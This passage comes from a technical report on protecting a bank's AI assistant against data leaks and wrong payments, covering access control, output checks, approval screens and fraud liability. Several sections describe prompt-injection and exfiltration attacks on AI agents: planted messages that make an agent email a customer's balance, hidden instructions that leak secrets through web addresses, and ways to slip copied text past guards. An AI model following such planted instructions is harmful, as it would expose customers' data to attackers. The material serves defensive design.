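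Deleting a record doesn't always remove its vector. Some databases only mark the vector as deleted and leave it in the index, and Liu and colleagues report that attackers can decode it until somebody rebuilds the index. How much text an attacker recovers depends heavily on the decoder. One decoder recovered almost nothing from unprotected medical notes because it worked poorly on medical language, so a low recovery score doesn't prove that the vectors are safe.

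A bank should restrict access to vectors as strictly as access to the letters they were made from, and rebuild the index after deleting a customer's records. Encrypting the vectors doesn't affect what the assistant can leak in a reply, because the search still gives the model the original text.

### Permissions that change

Someone who is allowed to read an account today may lose that right tomorrow, for example when a power of attorney ends. In Budigi and Sirigiri's split system, a document's vector was updated an average of 3.54 milliseconds after its permission data. That delay is too short to matter much, but if a bank copies permissions into its search index every night, a person who lost access at noon could continue to read the account until the next morning.

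To avoid this, the bank can label each chunk with its account number, which stays the same, and each time somebody asks a question, look up who may read that account. This also satisfies Arceo and Narsing's assumption that ownership labels never change.

Records can also stay in the conversation after the person loses permission to read them. If the assistant fetched a month of transactions before the power of attorney ended, they are still in the text the model reads. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permissions again at every turn. This helps only if code also removes the records that the person may no longer read.

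Labels can also be missing. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, a permission filter blocked unauthorised documents as long as every document had a correct label. They then removed 12.5% of the labels and treated unlabelled documents as open to everyone. The models again copied protected passages word for word, in 9.4–12.5% of cases. A bank should block access to unlabelled records, even though some customers will then be unable to find their own letters until someone adds the missing labels.

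### Joint accounts

A rule that compares each record with a single customer number would lock out one of the holders of a joint account. Budigi and Sirigiri's query allows for multiple holders because each document is stored with a list of permitted users. For a bank, keeping one list of holders for each account is simpler. Suppose Anna and Ben share an account and each also has one of their own. When Anna logs in, the assistant may read the joint account and Anna's own, but not Ben's.

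A harder case arises when both of them see the same answer, for example in a monthly summary that the bank sends to the couple. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* argues that a permission check at retrieval isn't enough when several people see the output. If R(u) is the set of records that person u may read, an answer for both may use only:

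R(Anna) ∩ R(Ben)

That leaves the joint account and any other records they share. FIDES applies the same rule to summaries.

Suppose a rent payment from Anna and Ben's joint account fails because Anna's monthly transfer arrived a day late. The assistant may tell Ben when the transfer arrived, since the date is on the joint statement, but not that Anna's own account was empty the day before.

If the assistant keeps notes from earlier conversations, the bank should store them under the person who was talking, not under the joint account. Otherwise, a new address that Anna mentions after separating from Ben could appear in an answer to him.

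## Checking replies for another customer's data

Another customer's data can reach a reply without a search, even if every search returns only the logged-in customer's records. Output validation is a last chance to catch that data, and it can cover tool calls as well as replies.

### Caches, sessions and memory

Many customers ask the same questions, so a bank can save money by storing answers in a cache and reusing them. This is harmless for a question about the fee for a foreign transfer. But if the cache stores an answer to "Why did my rent payment fail?", the next customer who asks may read about another customer's late salary. The assistant fetches no records for the second customer, so no permission check runs. A bank can prevent this by caching only general answers, or by storing each personal answer under both the customer's number and the question.

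Caches can also mix up the data behind a page. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains how this happened in 2023. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache and shared a pool of connections to it. The fault occurred in four steps:

1. A server requested one user's data over a connection.
2. The server cancelled the request before reading the response.
3. The response stayed in the connection, which returned to the pool.
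4. The server used the same connection for another user and read the first user's data.

The leftover data was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but sometimes the type matched and the server accepted the data. On 20 March, a change to the server sharply increased the number of cancelled requests. Some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. For 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window, the fault may also have exposed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers.

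A check on the model's replies would have missed the payment details, because they appeared on an account page and in confirmation emails that the model didn't write. OpenAI fixed the bug and added a check that cached data matches the user requesting it. A bank can add the same check by storing a customer number with each cached item and comparing it with the number in the session. This comparison is much easier before a model has turned the data into a sentence.

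Security Affairs described another ChatGPT cache fault from 2023. Web caches often store files ending in ".css", which control a page's appearance, because they are normally the same for every visitor. The researcher Gal Nagli found that a link adding that ending to ChatGPT's session address made the cache store the victim's name, email address and access key. An attacker who obtained the key could act as the victim, and checking replies would not help because the server would compare them with the victim's records and find a match.

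Data can also bypass the retrieval check through long-term memory, the notes an assistant keeps from earlier conversations. If code adds these notes to the model's input automatically, a note stored under the wrong customer appears in that customer's later conversations. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques in ChatGPT, some of which could let attackers obtain private information from users' saved memories. The bank should check permissions on notes just as it does on letters and transactions.

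### Data that leaves through a tool

In September 2026, Check Point Research, a security company's research group, reported a flaw that let one ChatGPT account receive data from another. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that ChatGPT ran code in containers that could not contact each other but could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. Any container could attach text to an item there, and any other container could read it.

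The attacker left instructions on this service and used a prompt or a shared conversation to make the victim's ChatGPT read them. In the demonstration, ChatGPT fetched the victim's email through a connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's session while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since blocked this route.

A check on the visible reply would have found nothing wrong, and a permission check on the email would have passed because the victim had the right to read it. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes a related weakness found earlier in the year, a path from the code-running environment to the public internet through which messages and uploaded files could leak.

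An assistant that explains failed payments doesn't need to run code written by the model, so a bank can leave out the code-execution tool. A bank that offers the tool has to check every service the containers share for places where one customer's session can write data that another's can read.

### Testing who owns each number

When another customer's data does reach a draft reply, the bank can look for identifiers, such as account numbers, card numbers and email addresses, and test whether this customer may see them. The test has four steps:

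1. Code extracts everything in the draft that looks like an identifier.
2. It normalises each one by removing spaces, hyphens and invisible characters and converting letters to capitals.
3. It tests the check digits of card and account numbers.
4. It looks up each identifier in a list of those the logged-in customer may see, and blocks the reply if one is missing from the list.

Normalising matters because an attacker can ask for a number with a dot after every digit. Liu and colleagues tested a similar trick against a guard that removed copied passages. With separators inserted into the text, a guard that compared exact text missed 44 of 46 copied passages from one model and all 62 from another. A guard that normalised the text first missed none.

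Code tests card numbers with the Luhn check. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total must be divisible by 10. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the total is 30.

International account numbers, or IBANs, use division by 97. Take the standard Dutch example NL91 ABNA 0417 1643 00. Code moves the first four characters to the end and replaces each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35. The result must leave a remainder of 1:

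101123100417164300232191 mod 97 = 1

About one in ten random digit strings passes the Luhn check, and about one in 97 passes the IBAN test, so these checks stop most invoice and order numbers from causing false alarms. To avoid missing a leaked number with one wrong digit, the bank could look up any string that starts like a Dutch IBAN, even if its check digits are wrong, because few harmless strings start that way.

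The list has to include more than the customer's own accounts. The landlord's account number belongs to the landlord, but a tenant who pays rent into it may see it. If I(r) is the set of identifiers in reply r and A(u) is the set that customer u may see, the rule is:

I(r) ⊆ A(u)

A(u) can contain the customer's accounts and cards, their saved payees and the accounts recorded in their transaction fields. Code should fetch this list from the database using the customer number of the session that will receive the reply. If code built the list from the records the model had just read, the numbers in a wrongly fetched record would be on the list too.

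The list shouldn't include numbers from free text. Then, in the rent case, a reply would fail the test if it gave the account number in the stranger's note as the landlord's. But the reply would pass if the stranger sent the two cents from that same account, because its number would also be in the transaction's sender field. The bank therefore can't use this list to decide which accounts the assistant may pay.

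An attacker can also spread a number over several replies. When Liu and colleagues split the copying over four turns, a guard that checked each reply separately missed 1 of 39 copied passages from one model and 4 of 52 from the other. A guard that also kept the earlier replies missed none.

The ownership test can also help the bank tell a leaked account number from one the model made up. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use of ChatGPT. The first reviewer closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it, fixed an underlying fault and paid a $2,000 reward, but did not confirm that the information was real or belonged to another user. A bank can look up a suspicious account number in its own records. If the number belongs to another customer, staff should investigate a leak. If it appears in nobody's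 records, the model probably invented it. The customer shouldn't receive the number in either case.

### Classifiers and rare leaks

A reply can reveal another customer's salary or illness without containing any identifier. Code could check that each amount in the draft appears in the customer's records, but this would block correct calculations, such as the 60-euro shortfall in the rent account, which does not appear in any record.

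A bank could instead have a classifier, such as a guardrail model, check whether the draft looks sensitive. This works badly because almost every useful answer from a bank's assistant looks sensitive, and a balance looks the same whether or not the reader owns the account.

When leaks are rare, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly harmless replies. Suppose the assistant sends one million replies, ten of which contain another customer's data. A classifier that catches 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies would flag nine or ten leaks and about 5,000 harmless replies.

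| | Blocked | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless replies | about 5,000 | about 994,990 | 999,990 |

Only about one blocked reply in 527 contains a leak. An employee who spent two minutes on each blocked reply would need 167 hours to review them all. For half of the blocked replies to contain leaks, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless reply in 105,000.

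The ownership test avoids most of these false alarms because it looks up a fact instead of judging how the text looks, but it still makes some errors. Suppose 1% of the million replies contain a sixteen-digit reference number that isn't on the customer's list. About 1,000 of these numbers would pass the Luhn check by chance. Code could then look them up among the cards the bank has issued. If the bank has issued ten million cards, a random number that passes the check has about a one in 100 million chance of matching one. This second lookup would remove nearly all the false alarms, but it would also miss other customers' cards from other banks.

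A classifier is more useful for detecting a sudden fault. If a broken cache put other customers' data into 1,000 of the 10,000 replies sent in an hour, the same classifier would flag about 950 leaks and only 45 harmless replies. The bank could set an alarm to go off when flags rise sharply, without blocking individual replies.

The check's error rates may also differ between languages. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which a model screening requests blocked attempts to extract data in English, but 7.5% of attempts in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili still leaked data.

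### Facts without copied wording

Some output checks compare the draft reply with protected documents and remove matching passages. Liu and colleagues tested how well this protects the facts in those documents. Their guard removed any run of eight words that matched a protected document. An automated attacker could make three requests, adapting each to the earlier answers. The test used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers, with three questions about each that the attacker didn't see.

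The results below are for the model Qwen3-8B. Copying means reproducing at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in a row, even if the attacker had to decode them.

| Protection | Copying | Hidden facts recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Copying guard | 0.0% | 48.3% |
| Permission filter and copying guard | 0.0% | 22.5% |

The guard stopped the copying, but the model could still state the facts in other words. The attacker recovered 3.3% of the facts after one request and 5.0% after two, so a test with only one request would have understated the leak.

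The permission filter did more to protect the facts. Some of the remaining 22.5% may not have been leaks, because the filter still let the model use documents that the attacker could ask about but not quote. The model may also have known some facts from training. It answered about 24% of a separate set of questions without any documents, and when only the guard was on, the attacker recovered far more facts from Wikipedia than from scientific papers.

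The size of the effect is uncertain. The 48.3% comes from 40 documents and has a 95% confidence interval of 36.7% to 60.8%. People also rated a separate sample of answers produced with the guard on. They judged that 7 of 18 answers from another model, Phi-4-14B, revealed a substantial part of the source, compared with none of 18 from Qwen3-8B.

A customer's balance wouldn't be in a model's training data, so an attacker couldn't extract it from there. But a copying guard would be even weaker at a bank, because a reply such as "she has 1,140 euros" is too short to contain a matching run of eight words. In tests on four models, the guard also changed between 7% and 17% of answers to ordinary questions.

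### The customer's own data, sent to a stranger

The ownership test can also miss attacks that target the logged-in customer's own data. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks on a fictional banking agent from AgentDojo. While carrying out a customer's task, the agent reads a planted message with instructions to email the attacker details such as the customer's balance and address. An attack counts as successful if any of the sensitive data leaks.

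Across 16 banking tasks, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models and 40% of the time against Llama 4. Most models protected passwords better than other data. Attacks that requested only a password succeeded only against Llama 4, while attacks that requested other data instead succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding other details to a password request made some models more likely to reveal the password.

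Alizadeh and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on 48 tasks, and about 15% of attacks succeeded. An injection detector had stopped every attack on GPT-4o in the original 16 tasks, and so had repeating the customer's request after each tool call. Neither defence stopped every attack on the larger set. The detector stopped nearly all of them but made the agent much less useful.

Attack messages succeeded slightly more often when they correctly named the user and the model (16.8%) than when they named neither (12.7%). Someone who sends a bank transfer often knows the recipient's name.

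These models are old, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 have much lower attack success rates on the Gray Swan benchmark. The two tests differ too much for a comparison to measure the improvement, but the 20% is no longer a good estimate for a current model.

*PEAR* (2025) includes a banking task with an urgent request, apparently from a customer whose account has been hacked, for the customer's details, balance, payments and a file containing a card PIN and their mother's maiden name. All of this belongs to the customer, so a reply containing it would pass the ownership test. An assistant has no reason to reveal a PIN to anyone, so the bank should keep PINs and security answers out of every record the assistant can fetch.

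### Links and tool arguments

To protect the customer's own data, the bank has to check where that data is sent. *The Framing Gap* (2026) gives an agent a made-up secret and counts a leak if the agent sends it to any web host except the trusted one or includes it in its reply. A bank would have to change the second condition, because a customer's balance belongs in a reply to that customer.

Other web addresses can carry data out too, not just image links. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), a blog post contained hidden instructions to open an address ending in "?data=" followed by the secret, and the attacker's server recorded the whole address. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) sent a fictitious person's birthday out of ChatGPT this way, and "20050226" appeared in the attacker's server log.

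Checking where a web address leads is more reliable than searching it for the customer's data, because an attacker can ask the model to reverse the digits or encode them as letters. The bank can allow links only to its own website and have ordinary code build them from a fixed list, so the model chooses "payment screen" but never writes the address. The app also shouldn't load images from outside addresses.

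The bank also has to test the app that displays the reply, because checking only the reply's text can miss what the app does when it displays that text. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports a flaw, since patched, in ChatGPT's preview of web pages. Specially written content could get around Lockdown Mode's restrictions and send out chat data.

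Each detail of a tool call needs a similar check. If the assistant can send email, code should accept only the address in the customer's profile. Less obviously, a transfer's free-text note can also carry data. A misled assistant could send a stranger one cent with the customer's balance in the note. Code can leave the note empty unless the customer wrote its exact text.

### Replies that appear before the check ends

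Many assistants display a reply word by word as the model writes it. If the check runs only on the finished text, the customer may already have read another customer's account number. Deleting the message afterwards doesn't help if the reader took a screenshot, and an image link in the reply may have sent data out as soon as the app displayed it.

The safest method is to hold the whole reply until the check ends. If the model takes three seconds to write an answer, the customer waits those three seconds plus the time for the check. This delay is acceptable for answers about accounts, and the app can show that the assistant is working. General answers about fees can still appear word by word if the model's input contained no customer data.

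Holding back a short piece of text is faster but catches less. An IBAN has at most 34 characters, or 42 with a space after every four. If code withholds the latest 50 characters, it can find an IBAN in the usual format before any of it appears on the screen. This check would miss an IBAN with a word between each pair of digits, and a classifier usually needs at least a whole sentence.

Some systems check text as the model writes it and go back when the text begins to match protected data. Liu and colleagues report that one such method still had a leakage rate of 24.3% on one measure.

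## When human approval of a transaction protects the customer

A misled assistant may prepare a rent payment that goes to a stranger's account but passes every earlier check. The customer can still stop the payment if the bank asks them to approve it and they notice the wrong account. Whether they notice depends on what the bank asks them to approve, what the screen shows and how often they have to answer.

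### Which actions need approval

If a bank required approval only for payments above a fixed amount, such as 500 euros, a customer with a higher rent would have to approve the same payment every month, while a payment of 490 euros to an account the customer has never paid would go through without approval. The rule would also not cover actions that move no money, such as the change of email address in the Instagram takeovers.

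Under EU payment rules, the checks a payment needs depend on the payee as well as the amount. The main check is strong customer authentication, in which customers prove their identity with at least two different kinds of evidence, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires a bank to use it when a customer adds someone to a list of trusted payees, but allows the bank to skip it for later payments to anyone on the list. If the assistant got a stranger onto that list, later payments to the stranger might need no approval. Approving a new trusted payee can therefore matter more than approving any single payment.

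The EU is preparing to replace these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The April compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) also requires strong authentication when a customer raises a spending limit or changes a password or contact details online. The Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0, but Parliament still has to vote (Berryman 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, the regulation will take effect in stages, 18 to 21 months after publication. Most of it therefore probably won't apply before the second half of 2028.

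A bank could sort the assistant's actions like this:

| Action | Main danger | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a saved payee the customer has paid before | Wrong amount, or paying the same bill twice | Customer |
| Paying an account for the first time | The account belongs to a thief | Customer, after a check of the payee's name |
| Adding a trusted payee | Later payments may need no approval | Customer |
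| Changing a phone number or email address | A thief receives the bank's security codes | Customer, with a notice to the old address |
| Raising a spending limit | A later theft can be larger | Customer, followed by a delay |
| Freezing a card | The customer can't pay for a while | None, if the customer can easily undo it |

Current rules let banks skip strong authentication for transfers between a customer's own accounts at the same bank. An assistant should still ask for approval first if the money will be hard to get back, as in the bunq case.

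The amount of a payment still matters, but the bank has to add up successive payments. The 2018 regulation lets a bank skip strong authentication for a remote payment of up to 30 euros if earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros or number no more than five. A thief could therefore take up to 130 euros under the limit on the total, or 180 euros under the limit on the number, before the bank had to require strong authentication. Malaysia's rules similarly apply a threshold of RM250 to the total of a day's transfers between individuals, according to Chua and colleagues.

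The model shouldn't decide whether an action needs approval, because a note that misleads it about the payee could also persuade it that the customer has already agreed. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose leaving this to ordinary code, which evaluates each request against fixed rules:

Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ)

Here q is the request, Π is the set of rules, d is the decision and Γ is a list of obligations attached to the decision. For a first payment to a new account, d could be "allow" and Γ could contain "get the customer's approval". The payment software would then not run until it had that approval.

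### Approval by the customer or by staff

The customer is usually the best person to approve a payment because only they know whom they meant to pay. An employee's approval also can't legally replace the customer's because, under the Council's text, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer has consented to it.

An employee can help when the bank suspects that somebody is deceiving the customer, because the fraudster hasn't been working to persuade the employee, who may also recognise the story from earlier cases. An employee can also help customers who can't log in, after verifying their identity outside the chat. For a routine rent payment, though, the employee knows less than the customer. The employee can see that the account is new, but can't tell whether the landlord really changed banks.

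Requiring two employees to approve an action makes sense when one dishonest or careless person could use it to harm many customers. Examples are changing the rule that determines which payments need approval and releasing a large payment that the bank has held back. The second employee should check the original records, because someone who reads only a colleague's summary will probably repeat the colleague's mistakes. A business customer that uses the assistant may also want two of its own people, such as a bookkeeper and a director, to approve large payments.

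### Tying the approval to one payment

Approving a payment protects customers only if the bank then makes exactly the payment they saw. EU rules require this through dynamic linking, which ties an approval to one amount and one payee. The bank must make the payer aware of both, and the authentication code the approval generates must match them. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. The UK has kept nearly the same wording in the FCA's *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*.

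For the rent, a bank could do it like this:

1. The model writes a tool call to prepare a payment of 1,200 euros to a saved payee.
2. Ordinary code finds the payee's real account number and stores the payment on the bank's server with a unique number. No money moves yet.
3. The bank's app fetches the stored payment and shows the amount, the payee's name and the account number. The model writes none of this screen.
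4. The customer approves with a fingerprint, and the phone computes a code.
5. The server computes the code again from the stored payment. If the two match, it marks the code as used and sends the money.

The code could be a keyed hash of the payment's details:

code = H(K, payment number, amount, account number, expiry time)

K is a secret key that the phone uses only after the customer scans a fingerprint. If the account number changed after the customer approved the payment, the server would compute a different code and reject the payment. Other designs are possible, because the regulation doesn't specify a technical solution and the code need not come from the payer's device (European Banking Authority, answer to a question about dynamic linking).

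The hash protects against changes made after the customer approves, but it can't correct a misleading screen. If the model wrote "Pay your landlord 1,200 euros?" above the Approve button but put the stranger's account number in its tool call, the code would still match the stranger's account. The 2018 regulation therefore also requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of the information the payer sees. For an assistant, the app should take every word on the approval screen from the stored payment and the bank's own records. It could add "You have never paid this account before", which a customer will notice more easily than an unfamiliar account number.

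At Ryt Bank, the customer has to choose Approve, Decline or Edit before a payment goes ahead. If the customer edits the amount, the bank has to create a new approval, since the old one covered a different payment.

The bank may accept each code only once, so one approval can't authorise two rent payments. The articles on authentication codes and dynamic linking set no lifetime for a code, but a bank should make it expire within minutes. Otherwise, if the payment got stuck and the bank retried the standing order, the old code could authorise a second payment to the landlord.

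### Approving several payments at once

Customers will also ask an assistant to pay all their bills. For a batch of payments, the regulation requires a code that is specific to the total amount and the payees. In a question published by the EBA, banks asked how to create such a code when a file contains thousands of account numbers. A hash can cover all of them because its length is fixed.

A hash of only the total and the payees would not detect swapped amounts. Suppose the customer approves 1,200 euros for the landlord and 40 euros for a gym. If an error swaps the two amounts, the total and the payees stay the same, but the gym receives 1,200 euros. The bank should hash each payee together with its amount.

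A long list is also hard to read. The app can put new payees and unusual amounts at the top, or ask about them separately, so the payment to the stranger's account isn't listed between the water bill and the phone bill.

### Standards for software that pays on a customer's behalf

When a customer uses an outside agent, the bank needs a way to learn exactly what the customer has approved. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another service without sharing a password. In its basic form, the permission can be as broad as the single word "payments". OAuth Rich Authorization Requests, an extension that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2023, lets the program ask for one particular action. A request for the rent might contain:

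```
{ "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "1200.00" },
  "creditorName": "Landlord",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "NL91ABNA0417164300" } }
```

The bank shows these details to the customer on its own page. If the customer agrees, the bank issues an access token, a digital pass that the agent presents when it makes the payment. The bank's payment software must then compare the payment with the details and refuse it if they differ. The extension supplies a format for the details but doesn't limit a token to one use, so the bank must enforce that limit. The bank must also check the account number against its own records, because a misled agent can submit correctly formatted details that contain the stranger's account number.

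The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, covers purchases from shops. In its first version, the customer signs a digital document called a mandate. A customer who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the goods and the price. For a purchase that the agent will make later, the customer signs an intent mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price. The signature lets the shop and the payment company verify what the customer agreed to.

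An intent mandate is convenient but gives weaker protection, because the agent can do anything that meets the conditions. "Buy running shoes for up to 120 euros" would let it buy the wrong shoes from a dishonest shop. Such a mandate is also hard to reconcile with dynamic linking, since the customer has approved neither an exact amount nor a particular payee. A bank could safely offer a narrower mandate, such as paying one known electricity company up to 150 euros a month, and tell the customer after each payment.

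### Whether customers notice mistakes

Even a perfect approval screen protects the customer only if someone reads it. Customers who make a transfer without an assistant typically go through five to eight screens in 30 to 45 seconds, according to Chua and colleagues, and choose the recipient themselves. An assistant removes most of these steps. The approval screen may then be the only place where the customer sees the payee, after the assistant has already proposed one.

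People tend to accept a computer's answers too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) studied this in a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, they missed it more often than participants who had no aid. They also followed some of its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Bank customers have a stronger reason to pay attention because their own money is at stake, but they have less to check against, since few people know their landlord's account number by heart.

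Frequent requests can make customers more likely to approve payments without checking them. A customer who approves 20 correct payments a month will have approved 1,200 after five years, learning each time that pressing Approve is safe. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) found in *Android Permissions* that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permission requests when installing it.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports data on more than 25 million browser warnings. Users continued past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, but past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty encryption certificates. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that customers ignore every message. It can test its own approval screen by showing volunteers prepared payments, a few with the wrong payee, and counting how many of the wrong ones they stop.

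Attackers can also target the approval step itself, so a bank has to include it in its security tests.

### What it costs to have staff check every payment

A bank that doubts its customers' attention might want employees to review each payment. Suppose the assistant prepares 80,000 payments a month and each review takes two minutes:

80,000 × 2 minutes = 160,000 minutes ≈ 2,670 hours

If each reviewer works about 157 hours a month, this takes 17 full-time reviewers, before allowing for holidays, night shifts or busy days around the end of the month. Requiring two employees to approve each payment doubles the number to 34. Customers would also have to wait, and many would use the ordinary payment screen instead.

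The reviewers might not catch many errors either. If 20 of the 80,000 payments are wrong, each reviewer will see about one wrong payment a month among some 4,700. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a payment is a different task, but wrong payments would be much rarer than the tools were.

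It makes more sense to let code choose which payments employees review. If rules select 2% of the payments, reviewers have 1,600 to check, which takes about 53 hours at two minutes each. Even at ten minutes each, long enough to call some customers, the bank would need fewer than two full-time reviewers. The saving is worthwhile only if the rules select most of the wrong payments. To check this, the bank should also have staff review a small random sample of the rest.

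### Customers who approve a fraudulent payment

In authorised push payment fraud, a criminal persuades a customer to send the money themselves. The approval screen can show the correct amount and account, and the customer approves because they believe the criminal's story. Dynamic linking does not protect against this fraud, because the bank makes the payment the customer agreed to.

This accounts for nearly half of the payment fraud losses that UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, reported for the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) gives the figures:

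| Type of fraud, UK, first half of 2026 | Losses | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised push payment fraud | £316m | up 22% |
| Unauthorised fraud | £343.5m | down 2% |
| Total | £659.5m | up 8% |

Cases of unauthorised fraud fell by 17%. Criminals may be turning to deception because stronger authentication has made it harder to steal without the customer's help, though these totals can't prove it.

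The figures cover all kinds of payments, and probably few of them involved an AI assistant. But an assistant could make the deception more convincing. If it reads the stranger's note and tells the customer "Your landlord has changed banks", the claim appears in the bank's own app, in the same style as true information about the account. The customer may approve the new account number for that reason. The approval screen should state where the number came from, for example "from a note in a transfer you received today".

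### Name checks, delays and limits

Before a transfer, the customer's bank can ask the recipient's bank whether the recipient's name matches the account number. In the rent case, the bank should send the landlord's name from the customer's saved payees. If it used the name in the note instead, the stranger could give their own name, perhaps claiming that the account belongs to the landlord's wife, and the check would report a match.

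A name mismatch warns the customer about something they couldn't have known. But a persuasive criminal can explain the mismatch in advance, or avoid it by giving the account's true name. UK banks began checking names in 2020, and authorised fraud still rose by 22% in the first half of 2026. Losses might have risen further without the checks, so the figures don't measure how much the checks help.

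The Council's text extends EU name checks to all credit transfers. A bank that fails to carry out the check properly must refund the customer if the payment goes wrong as a result. Banks have 27 months to comply with the rules on these checks, compared with 21 months for most other rules, according to Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

A delay gives the customer time to think or to call somebody. Under the same text, a higher spending limit that a customer requests online takes effect after four hours, unless the customer has opted out of the delay. Opting out also takes four hours, so a fraudster on the phone can't remove the delay by telling the customer to switch it off. The bank must notify the customer when somebody requests a higher limit. A four-hour delay also applies to a newly activated banking app. These rules aren't in force, so nobody can yet say how much fraud they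 will prevent.

Spending limits work even if the customer believes everything a fraudster says, because the bank must refuse a payment that exceeds the limit. If the customer has set a limit of 1,500 euros a day, a fraudster who persuades them to send 20,000 euros gets at most 1,500 on the first day. A limit on each payment would be much weaker, because the customer could send the 20,000 euros in fourteen payments. Limits also stop some legitimate payments, so a customer who buys a used car will have to plan ahead.

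The bank may also know something the customer doesn't. The Council's text requires the bank to suspend a payment if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud, and to tell the customer enough to understand the risk, although it need not notify them about an instant transfer. A name mismatch alone isn't a sufficient reason. In the rent case, the bank could add that the customer has never paid this account before, that the account sent them two cents the same day, and that the account also sent two cents to thousands of other people. A warning with those facts would be far more useful than a general message about scams.

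### Who bears the loss

The Kifid ruling suggests that customers find it harder to recover a loss that follows from their own decision, so a bank has a financial reason to ask for approval.

Current EU law distinguishes unauthorised payments from approved ones. A ruling in October 2026 clarified the customer's position on unauthorised payments. *Payment services* (2026), a press release from the EU Court of Justice, describes a Polish customer who entered her login details on a fake bank website and lost about 700 euros. Her bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. The court ruled that the bank had to refund her by the end of the next business day and could claim the money back afterwards if it proved gross negligence. A bank may withhold the refund only if it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities.

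The planned regulation would weaken this protection. Under the Council's text, a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence can delay the refund for up to 15 business days while it investigates, and can then refuse it with an explanation.

Applied to an AI assistant, that text would probably divide the losses as follows:

| What happened | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
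| The assistant paid the stranger and the bank never asked the customer | The bank |
| The customer approved the landlord's account, but the money went to another | The bank |
| A caller posing as the bank persuaded the customer to approve | The bank, if the customer promptly told it and the police and wasn't grossly negligent |
| The customer approved the stranger's account, believing it was the landlord's | The customer, unless the bank had reason to suspect fraud and failed to suspend the payment |
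| The customer approved a payment to the wrong saved payee | The customer, who would have to ask the recipient for the money |

The result in the first row follows from two rules. A payment that a third party initiates or changes without the customer's consent is unauthorised, and according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, the bank is liable for the full amount. The customer also bears no loss from an unauthorised payment if the bank used an exemption from strong authentication. A bank that lets its assistant send 30 euros without asking therefore bears the loss if the payment is unauthorised.

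Blue41's fake login request is a harder case. The impersonation rule applies when a criminal pretends to be the bank, uses a channel that appears to belong to it and persuades a consumer to approve a payment. A message inside the bank's app seems to fit that description well. If the criminal instead uses the stolen login details to make a payment, the payment is unauthorised, and the bank would struggle to show that the customer was grossly negligent in trusting its app. The impersonation rule probably wouldn't help the customer in the rent case, because the stranger there pretends to write on behalf of the landlord.

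A customer who approved a wrong payment may also be able to argue that the bank's service was deficient. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the bank has to prove that they did and that no "deficiency of the service" affected it. A record of strong authentication isn't necessarily enough to prove this. If the assistant presented a stranger's account as the landlord's, the customer could call that a deficiency. The bank would need to show what appeared on the approval screen and where each detail came from, so it should store both with the payment.

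Customers bear most fraud losses in some countries. In Ireland, they bore €84 million of the €112.7 million in fraud losses that payment providers recorded in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise*. The UK has required banks to reimburse most consumers who fall for authorised push payment fraud since October 2024. This gives UK banks a stronger reason to stop a suspicious payment that the customer has already approved.

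Michelle (2026) reports in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* that major US banks are warning customers they could have to pay for mistakes by AI agents. A bank has a better case for holding customers liable when they chose an outside agent than when the bank's own assistant made the mistake, because customers can't change that assistant's design.

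## How the controls work together on one request

A bank that may have to refund a wrong payment can't rely on the approval screen alone. The other three controls need to run in the right order to limit what the assistant can read, repeat and prepare before the customer sees that screen.

### From login to payment

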